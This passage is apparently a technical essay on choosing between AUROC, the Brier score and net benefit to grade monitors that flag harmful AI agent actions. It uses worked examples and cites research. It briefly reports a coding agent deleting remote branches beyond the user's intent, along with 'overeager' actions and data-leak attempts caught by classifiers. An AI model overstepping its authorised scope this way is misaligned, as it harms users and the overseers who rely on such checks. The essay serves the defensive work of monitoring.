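# Choosing between AUROC, the Brier score and net benefit when grading AI risk monitors

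## Monitors, forecasters and the decisions they feed

Companies that run large AI systems use automated monitors to watch for harm. A monitor scores what the system receives or produces, such as a user's prompt, a reply or a command about to run, with higher scores for cases more likely to be harmful. Forecasters, who may be people or models, estimate the probability of future events, such as criminals using a new model in a major cyberattack within a year of its release. People use these scores and probabilities to decide whether to call in a human reviewer, stop a run or hold back a release.

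Three measures for choosing between two monitors, or two forecasters, have serious defenders. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones. The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, measures how close the predicted probabilities are to the outcomes. Net benefit, from medical statistics, measures the value of the resulting decisions, once someone has specified how bad each kind of error is. The three can rank different monitors first on the same data, so a company that must decide when to escalate, halt or deploy must also decide which measure to use.

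### From a score to an alarm

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands for a user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

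Suppose a monitor scores each step of that run between 0 and 1, giving 0.02 to listing the branches and 0.70 to the delete command. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.50, the monitor raises an alarm at the delete command. If the threshold is 0.80, it raises no alarm and the deletion goes through.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of monitor. Text monitors use a second language model to read what goes into and out of the target model. Activation monitors, or probes, are small classifiers that work on the target model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it generates text. The main attraction of probes is their lower cost. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), checking every interaction with a comparably capable language model could double the bill, while a probe reuses activations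 that the model has already computed. A probe can also give a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word). The alarm then goes off at the first token whose score passes the threshold, so the whole run is in effect judged by its highest score.

Some monitors don't show a score. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, its coding agent, outputs only yes or no. A fast filter checks each action under instructions to "err on the side of blocking", which has the same effect as a low threshold. A slower check with written-out reasoning then reviews whatever the filter flagged.

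One argument for such monitors is that people do this work poorly when they have to do it all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In an experiment the company paid for, 1,053 professional testers each met one plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

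### How a forecaster differs

Monitoring is similar to diagnosis in medicine, and forecasting is similar to prognosis. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, distinguish diagnosis, where the patient's true state can be known now, from prognosis, where it can be known only later, and treat the two as much the same statistical problem.

The number of cases matters more for grading than the wait for outcomes. A coding monitor may score thousands of actions a day, and reviewers can label a sample of them the same day. A forecaster of serious AI incidents might answer thirty questions in a year, most of them about events that never occur.

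The forecaster also rarely makes the decision. Weather services, for example, issue forecasts for other people to act on. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces its cost model to a 1922 article by Ångström on weather warnings. In that model, a user either pays a fixed cost for protection or risks a larger loss. A fruit grower and an airport manager can reasonably choose different probability thresholds for acting on the same frost forecast. The forecaster cannot pick one threshold that suits both, so it does better to report the probability and let each user set their own.

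### Four outcomes, three rates

An alarm decision can end in four ways. Here they are for an invented monitor that scores 1,000 runs of a coding agent, 20 of them harmful:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful run | True alarm: 15 | Miss: 5 |
| Harmless run | False alarm: 49 | Correct pass: 931 |

The *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here 15 of 20, or 75%. People in other fields call it recall, sensitivity or the true positive rate. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, here 49 of 980, or 5%. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%.

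A reviewer who opens an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. In the table, 15 of the 64 alarms are real, about 23%. That share depends heavily on the base rate. If only 2 runs in 1,000 were harmful and the monitor kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, about 3% of its alarms would be real.

Anthropic has published these rates for an early version of its Claude Code classifier. The full pipeline blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls (single actions by the agent) from the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, for a detection rate of 83%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data it missed 5.7%, a detection rate of about 94%. A detection rate therefore depends on the set of harmful cases as well as on the monitor. The estimate for overeager actions is also imprecise, because nine misses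 in 52 cases are consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30% at 95% confidence. Anthropic gathered the harmful actions separately from the ordinary traffic, so the base rate can't be calculated from the two sets.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. An agent may make 200 checked tool calls in a long run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, about 55% of harmless runs of that length would set off at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. Anthropic's design allows for this by letting the agent try another route after a block, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session.

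### Discrimination and calibration

The three rates describe a monitor at one threshold. The scores themselves have two further properties that don't depend on the choice of threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between them.

*Discrimination* is how well the scores rank harmful cases above harmless ones. Suppose two harmful runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless runs score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful run scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a harmful run with a harmless one.

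*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If 200 runs each get a score of 0.10 and about 20 of them turn out to be harmful, the monitor is well calibrated at that score.

A monitor can rank runs well without giving accurate probabilities, and vice versa. Van Calster and colleagues use a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would appear safe, and her doctors would advise against the more extensive surgery. Conversely, if 2% of runs are harmful, a monitor that gives every run a score of 0.02 matches the observed frequency but can't distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones.

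Many monitors do not produce probabilities. A probe's raw output may be any number, and someone must convert it to a probability before assessing its calibration. Vickers and colleagues handle the same problem in blood markers with logistic regression, which uses past marker levels and known outcomes to fit a curve that maps each level to a probability between 0 and 1.

### The threshold probability

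A probability alone is not enough to make a decision. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a cancer model that gives a patient a 40% risk. If nobody knew whether 40% was high or low, nobody could use it to decide on a biopsy.

The costs of the two errors supply the missing number. Let *p* be the probability that a case is harmful. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a harmless case, compared with leaving it alone. Let *B* be what acting saves when the case is harmful, again compared with leaving it alone; *B* is therefore also the cost of a miss. Acting brings an expected saving of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. It is worthwhile when the saving is at least as large as the cost:

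*pB* ≥ (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) ≥ *C*, and so

*p* ≥ *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, at which acting and not acting are equally good. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, then *B* = 99*C* and the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. In a hundred cases at that probability, one is real on average, so acting on all of them saves 99*C* once and wastes *C* 99 times, and the gain equals the loss. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A threshold of 10% means that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 20% means four times.

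The argument is an old one in medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer used it to work out when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's result as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy patient. This is the same formula with *H* in place of *C*. In the weather model, the user pays for protection whether or not the frost arrives, so protection saves the loss *L* minus the cost *C* when it does, and the threshold reduces to *C*/*L*.

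Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the formula assumes the probability and the values are independent, and goes wrong when the same event enters both. This applies to monitors too, so whoever sets *B* must first decide what *p* is the probability of. If *p* is the chance that a command is malicious, *B* has to allow for malicious commands that would have failed anyway. If *p* is the chance of actual damage, it already accounts for those failures, and adjusting *B* for them would count them twice.

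The formula also assumes that *p* is right. Flores and colleagues prove that the best cut-off on a calibrated monitor's score is the threshold probability itself. But if a monitor's scores are all ten times too low and the operator follows the formula and sets the cut-off at 10%, only cases that are certain to be harmful will raise an alarm. The operator could fix this by moving the cut-off to 1%, but finding the right cut-off takes the same knowledge as recalibrating the scores.

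The choice of threshold should depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A common method instead picks the threshold with the largest gap between detection rate and false-alarm rate. Van Calster and colleagues reject this method because it treats the two rates as equally important and implicitly puts the best threshold at the base rate. In the invented example, that threshold would be 2%, which treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm only because 2% of the runs were harmful.

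It is harder to agree on how bad each kind of error is than to agree on data. When the same group discussed the ovarian model with clinicians from several countries, the plausible thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as needless extensive surgery, and at 40% it counts as only 1.5 times as bad.

### Escalate, halt, deploy

These numbers inform three decisions: whether to *escalate* (send a case to a human reviewer), *halt* (stop a run or a whole system) or *deploy* (release a system for use).

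Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes monitors that flag anomalies in an agent's behaviour and then either halt the agent or escalate to a person. It treats these controls as more necessary when actions are more serious and harder to reverse. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. Escalation can also pass through several automated stages before it reaches a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic that escalates from activation probes to a model-based reviewer, then to an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

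Deployment decisions concern a whole system rather than a single case, so they rely more on forecasts. Deployment can also happen in steps. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own protections.

Each decision has its own *B* and *C*, and so its own threshold. A needless review may waste a few minutes, while a needless halt may waste a night's work, so an operator might send a run to a reviewer when the probability of harm reaches 1% but halt it only at 30%. A run with a 5% probability of harm would then be reviewed while it keeps running.

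The three measures assess different parts of this chain. AUROC measures only discrimination, so it does not depend on calibration or the choice of threshold. The Brier score measures how close the predicted probabilities are to actual outcomes, so it depends on both discrimination and calibration. Net benefit counts true alarms at one chosen threshold and subtracts false alarms, weighted by the exchange rate that the threshold implies.

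## Two monitors on which the three measures disagree

In this invented example, two monitors score the same 10,000 runs of a coding agent, 100 of which are harmful. Each monitor either flags a run or leaves it unflagged. The broad monitor flags 90 harmful runs and 990 harmless ones. The narrow monitor flags 50 harmful runs and 10 harmless ones.

Each monitor then gives every run a probability equal to the true frequency of harm in that run's group, so both monitors are perfectly calibrated. For example, the broad monitor flags 1,080 runs, of which 90 are harmful, so it gives each flagged run a probability of 8.33%.

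| | Broad monitor | Narrow monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs (harmful / harmless) | 90 / 990 | 50 / 10 |
| Probability given to flagged runs | 8.33% | 83.3% |
| Unflagged runs (harmful / harmless) | 10 / 8,910 | 50 / 9,890 |
| Probability given to unflagged runs | 0.11% | 0.50% |

A flag is not yet an alarm in this example, since the operator still has to choose a threshold.

### AUROC

AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful run outscores a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counted half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

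AUROC = Pr(*S*⁺ > *S*⁻) + ½ Pr(*S*⁺ = *S*⁻),

where *S*⁺ is the score of the harmful run and *S*⁻ the score of the harmless one.

Pairing each of the 100 harmful runs with each of the 9,900 harmless runs gives 990,000 pairs. Under the broad monitor, the harmful run scores higher in 90 × 8,910 = 801,900 pairs. Another 178,200 pairs tie because both runs fall in the same group. Counting each tie as half gives 891,000 out of 990,000, an AUROC of 0.90. Under the narrow monitor, the harmful run scores higher in 494,500 pairs and ties in 495,000, for an AUROC of 0.75.

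The broad monitor has a much higher AUROC. The narrow monitor gives half the harmful runs the same score as nearly all the harmless ones, and each of those tied pairs counts for only half a point.

For a monitor with two groups, AUROC equals (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2, where both rates are those that result from acting on every flag. A rise of one percentage point in detection therefore offsets a rise of one percentage point in false alarms. Here, one point of detection is a single harmful run and one point of false alarms is 99 harmless runs, so comparing these two monitors by AUROC amounts to treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio comes only from the base rate, as it does when an operator picks the threshold with the largest gap between the two rates.

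### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *n* is the number of runs, *pᵢ* is the probability given to run *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if that run was harmful and 0 if it was not. Lower is better.

For the broad monitor, the 90 harmful runs in the flagged group each contribute (0.0833 − 1)² = 0.84, and the 990 harmless runs each contribute 0.0833² = 0.0069, for a total of 82.5. The unflagged group adds 10.0, nearly all of it from the ten missed runs. Dividing the sum of 92.5 by 10,000 gives a Brier score of 0.0092. The same calculation for the narrow monitor gives 8.3 for the flagged group and 49.7 for the unflagged group, for a Brier score of 0.0058.

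The narrow monitor has the better Brier score. The broad monitor flags 90 harmful runs but gives each a probability of only 8.33%, so the squared error on each is 0.84, almost as large as if the monitor had missed it. The narrow monitor flags fewer harmful runs but gives each a probability of 83.3%, which reduces the squared error on each to 0.03.

All these Brier scores are small because harm is rare. Giving every run a 1% probability of harm would score 0.0099. The broad monitor improves on that by about 7%, and the narrow one by about 41%.

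### Net benefit

Net benefit needs one more input, the threshold probability *t*. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, give the formula as

Net benefit = (true alarms / *n*) − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*).

The last factor is the exchange rate between the two errors: 1/99 at a threshold of 1%, and 1 at a threshold of 50%.

Suppose an operator sends a run to a human reviewer when the monitor gives it a risk of at least 1%. Both monitors give their flagged runs a risk above 1% and their unflagged runs a risk below it, so the reviewer sees all the flagged runs and no others. The broad monitor's net benefit is 0.0090 − 0.0990/99 = 0.0080, and the narrow monitor's is 0.0050 − 0.0010/99 ≈ 0.0050. The broad monitor sends 1,080 runs to review and the narrow one 60, but the extra work is worthwhile when a miss is as bad as 99 wasted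 reviews.

Now suppose the operator halts a run only when its predicted risk is at least 50%. The broad monitor never gives a run more than 8.33%, so it raises no alarms and its net benefit is 0. The narrow monitor still raises its 60 alarms, for a net benefit of 0.0050 − 0.0010 = 0.0040.

Two policies need no monitor. Acting on no runs produces no true or false alarms, so its net benefit is always 0. Acting on every run catches all 100 harmful runs but also raises 9,900 false alarms.

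| Threshold probability | Broad monitor | Narrow monitor | Act on everything | Act on nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0.0090 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0080 | 0.0050 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.0038 | 0.0049 | −0.0421 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.0040 | −0.9800 | 0 |

The two policies without a monitor are equally good at 1% because, as Millard and colleagues point out, they always have equal net benefit at the base rate. At 0.1% neither monitor adds anything, because a miss is so harmful that even unflagged runs are worth reviewing, and both monitors raise an alarm on every run.

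The broad monitor flags 40 more harmful runs than the narrow one and 980 more harmless ones, or 24.5 false alarms for each additional catch. The two are therefore equally good when a miss is 24.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of 1/25.5, or about 3.9%. The broad monitor is better at thresholds from 0.11% to about 3.9%, and the narrow monitor is better from there to 83.3%. Above 83.3%, neither raises an alarm.

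Margins in net benefit can be compared between monitors at the same threshold, but Millard and colleagues warn against comparing them across thresholds. Net benefit is measured in true alarms, and a true alarm is worth 99 false ones at the 1% threshold but only one at 50%. We therefore can't conclude that the narrow monitor's lead of 0.0040 at 50% outweighs the broad monitor's lead of 0.0030 at 1%.

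### The same ranking with wrong probabilities

Both monitors have so far given accurate probabilities. Suppose the broad monitor flags the same runs but gives them a 90% chance of harm instead of 8.33%, and gives the unflagged runs 2% instead of 0.11%. Its average estimate is then 11.5%, when the real figure is 1%.

| | Broad, calibrated | Broad, overstated | Narrow, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
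| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.0092 | 0.0816 | 0.0058 |
| Net benefit at 1% | 0.0080 | 0 | 0.0050 |
| Net benefit at 5% | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.0049 |
| Net benefit at 50% | 0 | −0.0900 | 0.0040 |

AUROC stays at 0.90 because every flagged run still outscores every unflagged one. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any rescaling that keeps all scores in the same strict order leaves AUROC unchanged, because every pairwise comparison stays the same. A rescaling that merges different scores can change AUROC because it creates ties.

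The Brier score gets almost nine times worse and is now far above the 0.0099 that always predicting 1% would score. Nearly all of the increase comes from the 990 harmless runs that the monitor now rates as 90% likely to be harmful.

Wrong probabilities harm decisions only when they move runs across the threshold in use. At a 1% threshold, even the unflagged runs now reach it, so the monitor raises an alarm on all 10,000 runs and its net benefit falls to 0. At 50%, the flagged runs produce 990 false alarms and 90 true ones, and the net benefit of −0.0900 is worse than having no monitor. At 5%, nothing changes, because the flagged runs are still above the threshold and the unflagged runs are still below it.

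A high AUROC therefore makes good decisions possible but does not guarantee them. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) proves a version of this for the area under the decision curve, which plots net benefit against threshold probability. The maximum possible area rises with AUROC, but the minimum does not depend on it.

Someone with outcomes to check against can easily repair the forecast. Replacing 90% with the observed 8.33%, and 2% with the observed 0.11%, restores every figure in the first column. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) describes a general procedure that sorts the cases by stated probability and replaces the probabilities with observed frequencies, merging neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency falls as the stated probability rises. On the cases used for the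 correction, the recalibrated forecast does at least as well as the original at every threshold.

Millard and colleagues suggest drawing the decision curve twice, once with the original scores and once with the best net benefit that recalibration could achieve. The gap between the curves is the net benefit that could be gained from better probabilities alone. In their simulation of 10,000 cases, a fifth of them positive, the gap is large at thresholds between 10% and 60%.

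Miscalibration can also change which of two real forecasts gets the better Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared daily solar flare forecasts over 577 days, about 30% of which had flares. Trinity College Dublin's forecast separated flare days from quiet days better than the Korean Space Weather Agency's did, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.193 against 0.184, because its probabilities were further from the observed frequencies. By their breakdown of the scores, recalibrating both forecasts would give Dublin the better score, at about 0.159 against 0.176.

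### Crossing ROC curves and distant thresholds

Recalibration does not resolve the original disagreement, because both monitors were already calibrated. The measures disagree there because of the shapes of the monitors' ROC curves, which plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls from the top of the scale to the bottom.

The narrow monitor's curve rises steeply to a detection rate of 50% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, then climbs slowly to the top right corner of the graph. The broad monitor's curve rises less steeply but reaches 90% detection at 10% false alarms. Points between each curve's corners show what an operator would get by acting on a random share of a group. The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 5.9%. Below that rate, the narrow monitor detects more harm for the same false alarms, and above it the broad monitor does.

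AUROC is the area under the whole ROC curve, so it includes the broad monitor's advantage to the right of the point where the two curves cross. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless runs cannot use that part of the curve.

The curves of real monitors can cross in this way too. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained several probes on a Llama model to detect high-stakes conversations, where a bad answer could have serious consequences, and tested them on 2,984 real conversations unlike the training data. One probe had an AUROC of 0.737 and another 0.686, a gap well outside the margins of error. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the first detected 2.3% of the high-stakes conversations and the second 5.5%, so neither would be much use at that setting. These detection figures are rough, because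 a 1% rate means only about 15 false alarms if the test set was evenly balanced, as its name indicates.

Monitors can have such differences even when their AUROCs are equal. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) compares language models that judge an agent's actions on 132 test items. Three of them have an AUROC of about 0.81, but their ROC curves visibly differ at low false-alarm rates, where an operator would have to run them.

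Gao took a probe that predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request and retrained it to rank well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the chosen threshold the detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This shows only that a probe's alarms can improve while its AUROC falls. Gao had already looked at the test results, and a similar attempt aimed at false-alarm rates up to 5% cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

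When curves cross, which monitor is better depends on the threshold, and an average over many thresholds can hide the result at the one that matters. The Brier score is in effect an equally weighted average of losses over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. The broad monitor has the lower loss over less than four percentage points of that range and the narrow one over nearly eighty, so the narrow one has the better average. Millard and colleagues prove that at any single threshold this loss and net benefit always favour the same monitor, so any disagreement between the Brier score and net benefit comes from the averaging. AUROC is also an average over thresholds, with weights that depend on the monitor's own scores.

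AUROC and the Brier score can therefore agree with each other and both favor the wrong monitor for a particular operator. Suppose an improved narrow monitor flags 85 harmful runs and still only 10 harmless ones, with its probabilities adjusted to match. Its AUROC rises to 0.92 and its Brier score improves to 0.0024, and it now beats the broad monitor on both. But the broad monitor still flags five more harmful runs while raising 980 more false alarms, or 196 for each additional catch. Anyone who thinks a miss is 300 times as bad as a false alarm should still choose the broad monitor. Flores and colleagues report a similar published case, in which the breast-cancer model with the worst overall Brier score was the best within the range of thresholds that doctors use.

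### When the measures must agree

If both monitors are calibrated and one monitor's ROC curve is never below the other's, then all three measures, computed on the same set of cases, will agree on which monitor is better.

The reasoning starts from net benefit written in terms of rates. With a base rate of π, it is

π × detection rate − (1 − π) × false-alarm rate × *t* / (1 − *t*).

At any threshold, a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate raises net benefit. If monitor A's ROC curve is never below monitor B's, then wherever B operates on its curve, A can operate at the same false-alarm rate with a detection rate at least as high. A can therefore match or beat B's net benefit at every threshold.

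A's ROC curve shows what it could achieve with a well-chosen cut-off. Because A is calibrated, its best cut-off is the threshold probability itself, so its net benefit is at least as high as B's at every threshold. The two may tie at some thresholds, for instance where both monitors raise an alarm on everything. A's Brier score is no higher than B's, because the score averages losses across thresholds and A's loss is never higher. A's AUROC is at least as high as B's because A's curve is never below B's.

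The solar-flare forecasts show what happens without calibration. The Dublin forecast had the upper ROC curve and still lost on the Brier score.

Dimitriadis and colleagues prove the converse. If one calibrated forecast has losses at least as low as another's at every threshold, its ROC curve is never below the other's. They also prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross exactly as many times as their curves of loss against threshold. The ROC curves of the broad and narrow monitors cross once, at a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, and their loss curves cross once, at a threshold of 3.9%. So when two calibrated monitors have crossing ROC curves, the better one always depends on how an operator weighs misses against false alarms.

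A third equivalent condition is sharpness. One calibrated forecast beats another everywhere exactly when its probabilities spread out further towards 0 and 1. Neither invented monitor is sharper than the other. The narrow one gives its flagged runs a higher probability of harm (83.3% against 8.33%), and the broad one gives its unflagged runs a lower probability of harm (0.11% against 0.50%). An operator needs probabilities close to 1 to decide which runs to halt, and probabilities close to 0 to decide which can go unreviewed.

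Economists and statisticians call this Blackwell's order, after David Blackwell, who studied it in the early 1950s. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies it to calibrated predictors: one dominates another if it is at least as useful for every decision problem. The order is partial, so in many pairs neither predictor dominates the other. For such pairs, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), which deals with medical classification, "there is no context-free ranking". A different single number would not fix this, because the monitors are better for different people.

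It is harder to establish how often the choice of measure changes the winner in practice, but some of the best evidence comes from medicine and biology. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 23 prediction models on each of 48 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Replacing AUROC with the Brier score changed the top model on 26 of the 48 datasets. The top model changed on 16 of the 23 datasets where one outcome was more than twice as common as the other.

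Those counts overstate the conflict somewhat, because the leading models are often nearly level and a small change in the measure can reorder them. The area under the precision-recall curve, which like AUROC mainly grades ranking, ordered the full list of models in much the same way as AUROC but still put a different model first on 19 datasets. The correlation between the full orderings is a better guide to how much two measures disagree. The median correlation between AUROC and the Brier score was 0.77 on the more balanced datasets and 0.50 on the less balanced ones. The study did not compute net benefit, and an imbalance of 2 to 1 is very mild compared with the 99 to 1 of the invented monitors.

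## The case for measuring ranking

The broad monitor had the higher AUROC but was the wrong choice for an operator who wanted to halt runs. Defenders of AUROC can accept that, because their case is that a tester can calculate it while knowing very little about how people will use the monitor. Even Hand (2009), AUROC's best-known critic, grants much of this. *Measuring classifier performance* lists among AUROC's merits that it is a single number, needs no choices from the user, and gives different researchers the same value from the same data.

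### What the tester does not need to know

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tester can use it to compare a probe whose raw scores run from −40 to 15 with one that scores between 0 and 1. It makes sense to check the order first because an operator can recalibrate the scores later, but rescaling that preserves the order can't fix a monitor that ranks harmful runs below harmless ones.

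AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, because it compares harmful runs with harmless ones in pairs. If 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, a tester would have to label about ten million runs from real traffic to find 1,000 harmful ones. Testers often collect the two groups separately instead, in roughly equal numbers. The AUROC on such a set is a fair estimate of the AUROC in real traffic, as long as the runs in each group are typical of that group in real traffic.

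That condition is easy to break, because harmless cases in a test set are often easier to recognise than those in real use. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) cites a test by Schwarz that paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic. The AUROC of activation probes fell to between 0.59 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

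Measuring ranking also lets the tester leave the threshold to the operator. A probe's developer may not know whether a customer will use it to send runs to a reviewer or to halt them, so it makes sense to publish a number that appears to assume neither use.

### A queue of unknown length

AUROC has its clearest practical meaning when reviewers open the most suspicious cases in a queue first. If tied cases come in random order, reviewers will on average open a fraction 1 − AUROC of the harmless cases before reaching a randomly chosen harmful one. That is 10% of the 9,900 harmless runs (990) with the broad monitor and 25% (about 2,480) with the narrow one.

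Suppose nobody knows how far down the queue the reviewers will get, and every stopping point is equally likely, from opening nothing to opening everything. Hand gives the average detection rate in that case as

π/2 + (1 − π) × AUROC,

where π is the base rate. This comes to about 90% for the broad monitor and 75% for the narrow one. Since the base rate is the same for both, the monitor with the higher AUROC always finds more harm on average.

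Flores and colleagues recommend AUROC for this kind of problem, in which cases compete for a limited resource and nobody yet knows how much of it there will be. Their example is beds in intensive care. (When the number is known, it is simpler to count the harmful cases that fit within it.)

The weak point is the assumption that every stopping point is equally likely. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, accept AUROC as a consistent measure for screening with limited resources, but call this assumption "seldom if ever appropriate". Reviewers who open 60 of the 10,000 runs would find 50 harmful ones with the narrow monitor and about 5 with the broad one. The broad monitor finds more only when they open more than about 635. If a company's staff can read at most a few per cent of runs, almost none of the stopping points in that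 average will ever occur.

### How widely people use it

AUROC is popular well beyond queues. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to check how 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences evaluated yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy, the share of cases that a classifier gets right, was the most common measure at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. More than half of the relevant papers at both used it. AUROC was the second most common measure at those conferences and the most common at CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. The survey covers classifiers of every kind, so it provides little evidence about AI monitors in particular.

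Hand and Anagnostopoulos estimated that by about 2012, more than 6,000 scientific papers a year were already using AUROC. They also report that retail banks in the UK and the EU mostly judge their credit-scoring models by the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUROC − 1 and so ranks models in the same order as AUROC does.

A stronger argument for AUROC than its popularity is that people who care a great deal about decisions also support it. In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2025) assess 32 measures for medical use. The group includes Vickers, who helped to develop net benefit. They recommend that every study report AUROC, along with a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the probabilities the model gives to people with and without the condition.

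In the preprint of that paper, Van Calster and colleagues respond to the common complaint that AUROC misleads when the event is rare. Critics say that it hides how hard it is to detect most cases without false alarms far outnumbering them, and that it ignores the consequences of errors. The researchers reply that AUROC measures discrimination, which has nothing to do with those consequences, and that there are "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" for doing only that. They add that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. Their ovarian cancer model scored 0.91 on 894 women, but a surgeon could not tell from that figure alone whether to rely on the model.

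This defence is sound, but it only justifies including AUROC in a report on a monitor, not using it alone to choose between two monitors.

### Hand's objection

An operator who sends every run with at least a 1% risk to a reviewer judges each run separately instead of working through a queue. The decision depends on the run's score and the costs of false alarms and misses, however many other runs look suspicious that day. Hand found that comparing monitors by AUROC for such decisions means averaging regret over many thresholds, with each threshold weighted according to the monitor's own scores.

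The derivation is short if the scores are calibrated. Take the costs *B* and *C* from the threshold formula and scale them so that they add up to 1. At a threshold probability of *t*, a false alarm then costs *t* and a miss costs 1 − *t*. The monitor's regret, its average cost per case compared with perfect decisions, is

*R*(*t*) = (1 − π) × *t* × false-alarm rate + π × (1 − *t*) × miss rate,

where the miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate and both rates are those at threshold *t*.

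Now pick a case at random, use its score *s* as the threshold, work out *R*(*s*), and average the result over all cases. Call this average E[*R*(*s*)]. Because the monitor is calibrated, a fraction *s* of the cases with score *s* are harmful. Averaging something over all cases with weight *s* is therefore the same as averaging it over the harmful cases only and multiplying by π. Averaging with weight 1 − *s* is the same as averaging over the harmless cases and multiplying by 1 − π. This gives

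E[*R*(*s*)] = π(1 − π) × (average false-alarm rate at harmful cases' scores) + π(1 − π) × (average miss rate at harmless cases' scores).

The first bracket is the chance that a random harmless case outscores a random harmful one. The second is the chance that a random harmful case scores below a random harmless one, which is the same event. Each is equal to 1 − AUROC. (Tied pairs count in full in the first bracket and not at all in the second, which averages out to a half.) So E[*R*(*s*)] = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC), and rearranging gives the form in which Flores and colleagues state the result:

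AUROC = 1 − E[*R*(*s*)] / (2π(1 − π)).

The two invented monitors show why this is a problem. Each gives only two scores, so each has only two thresholds, and a threshold gets more weight when more runs have that score.

| Monitor | Threshold | Weight in the average | One miss is as bad as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.11% | 89.2% | 891 false alarms |
| Broad | 8.33% | 10.8% | 11 false alarms |
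| Narrow | 0.50% | 99.4% | 198 false alarms |
| Narrow | 83.3% | 0.6% | 0.2 false alarms |

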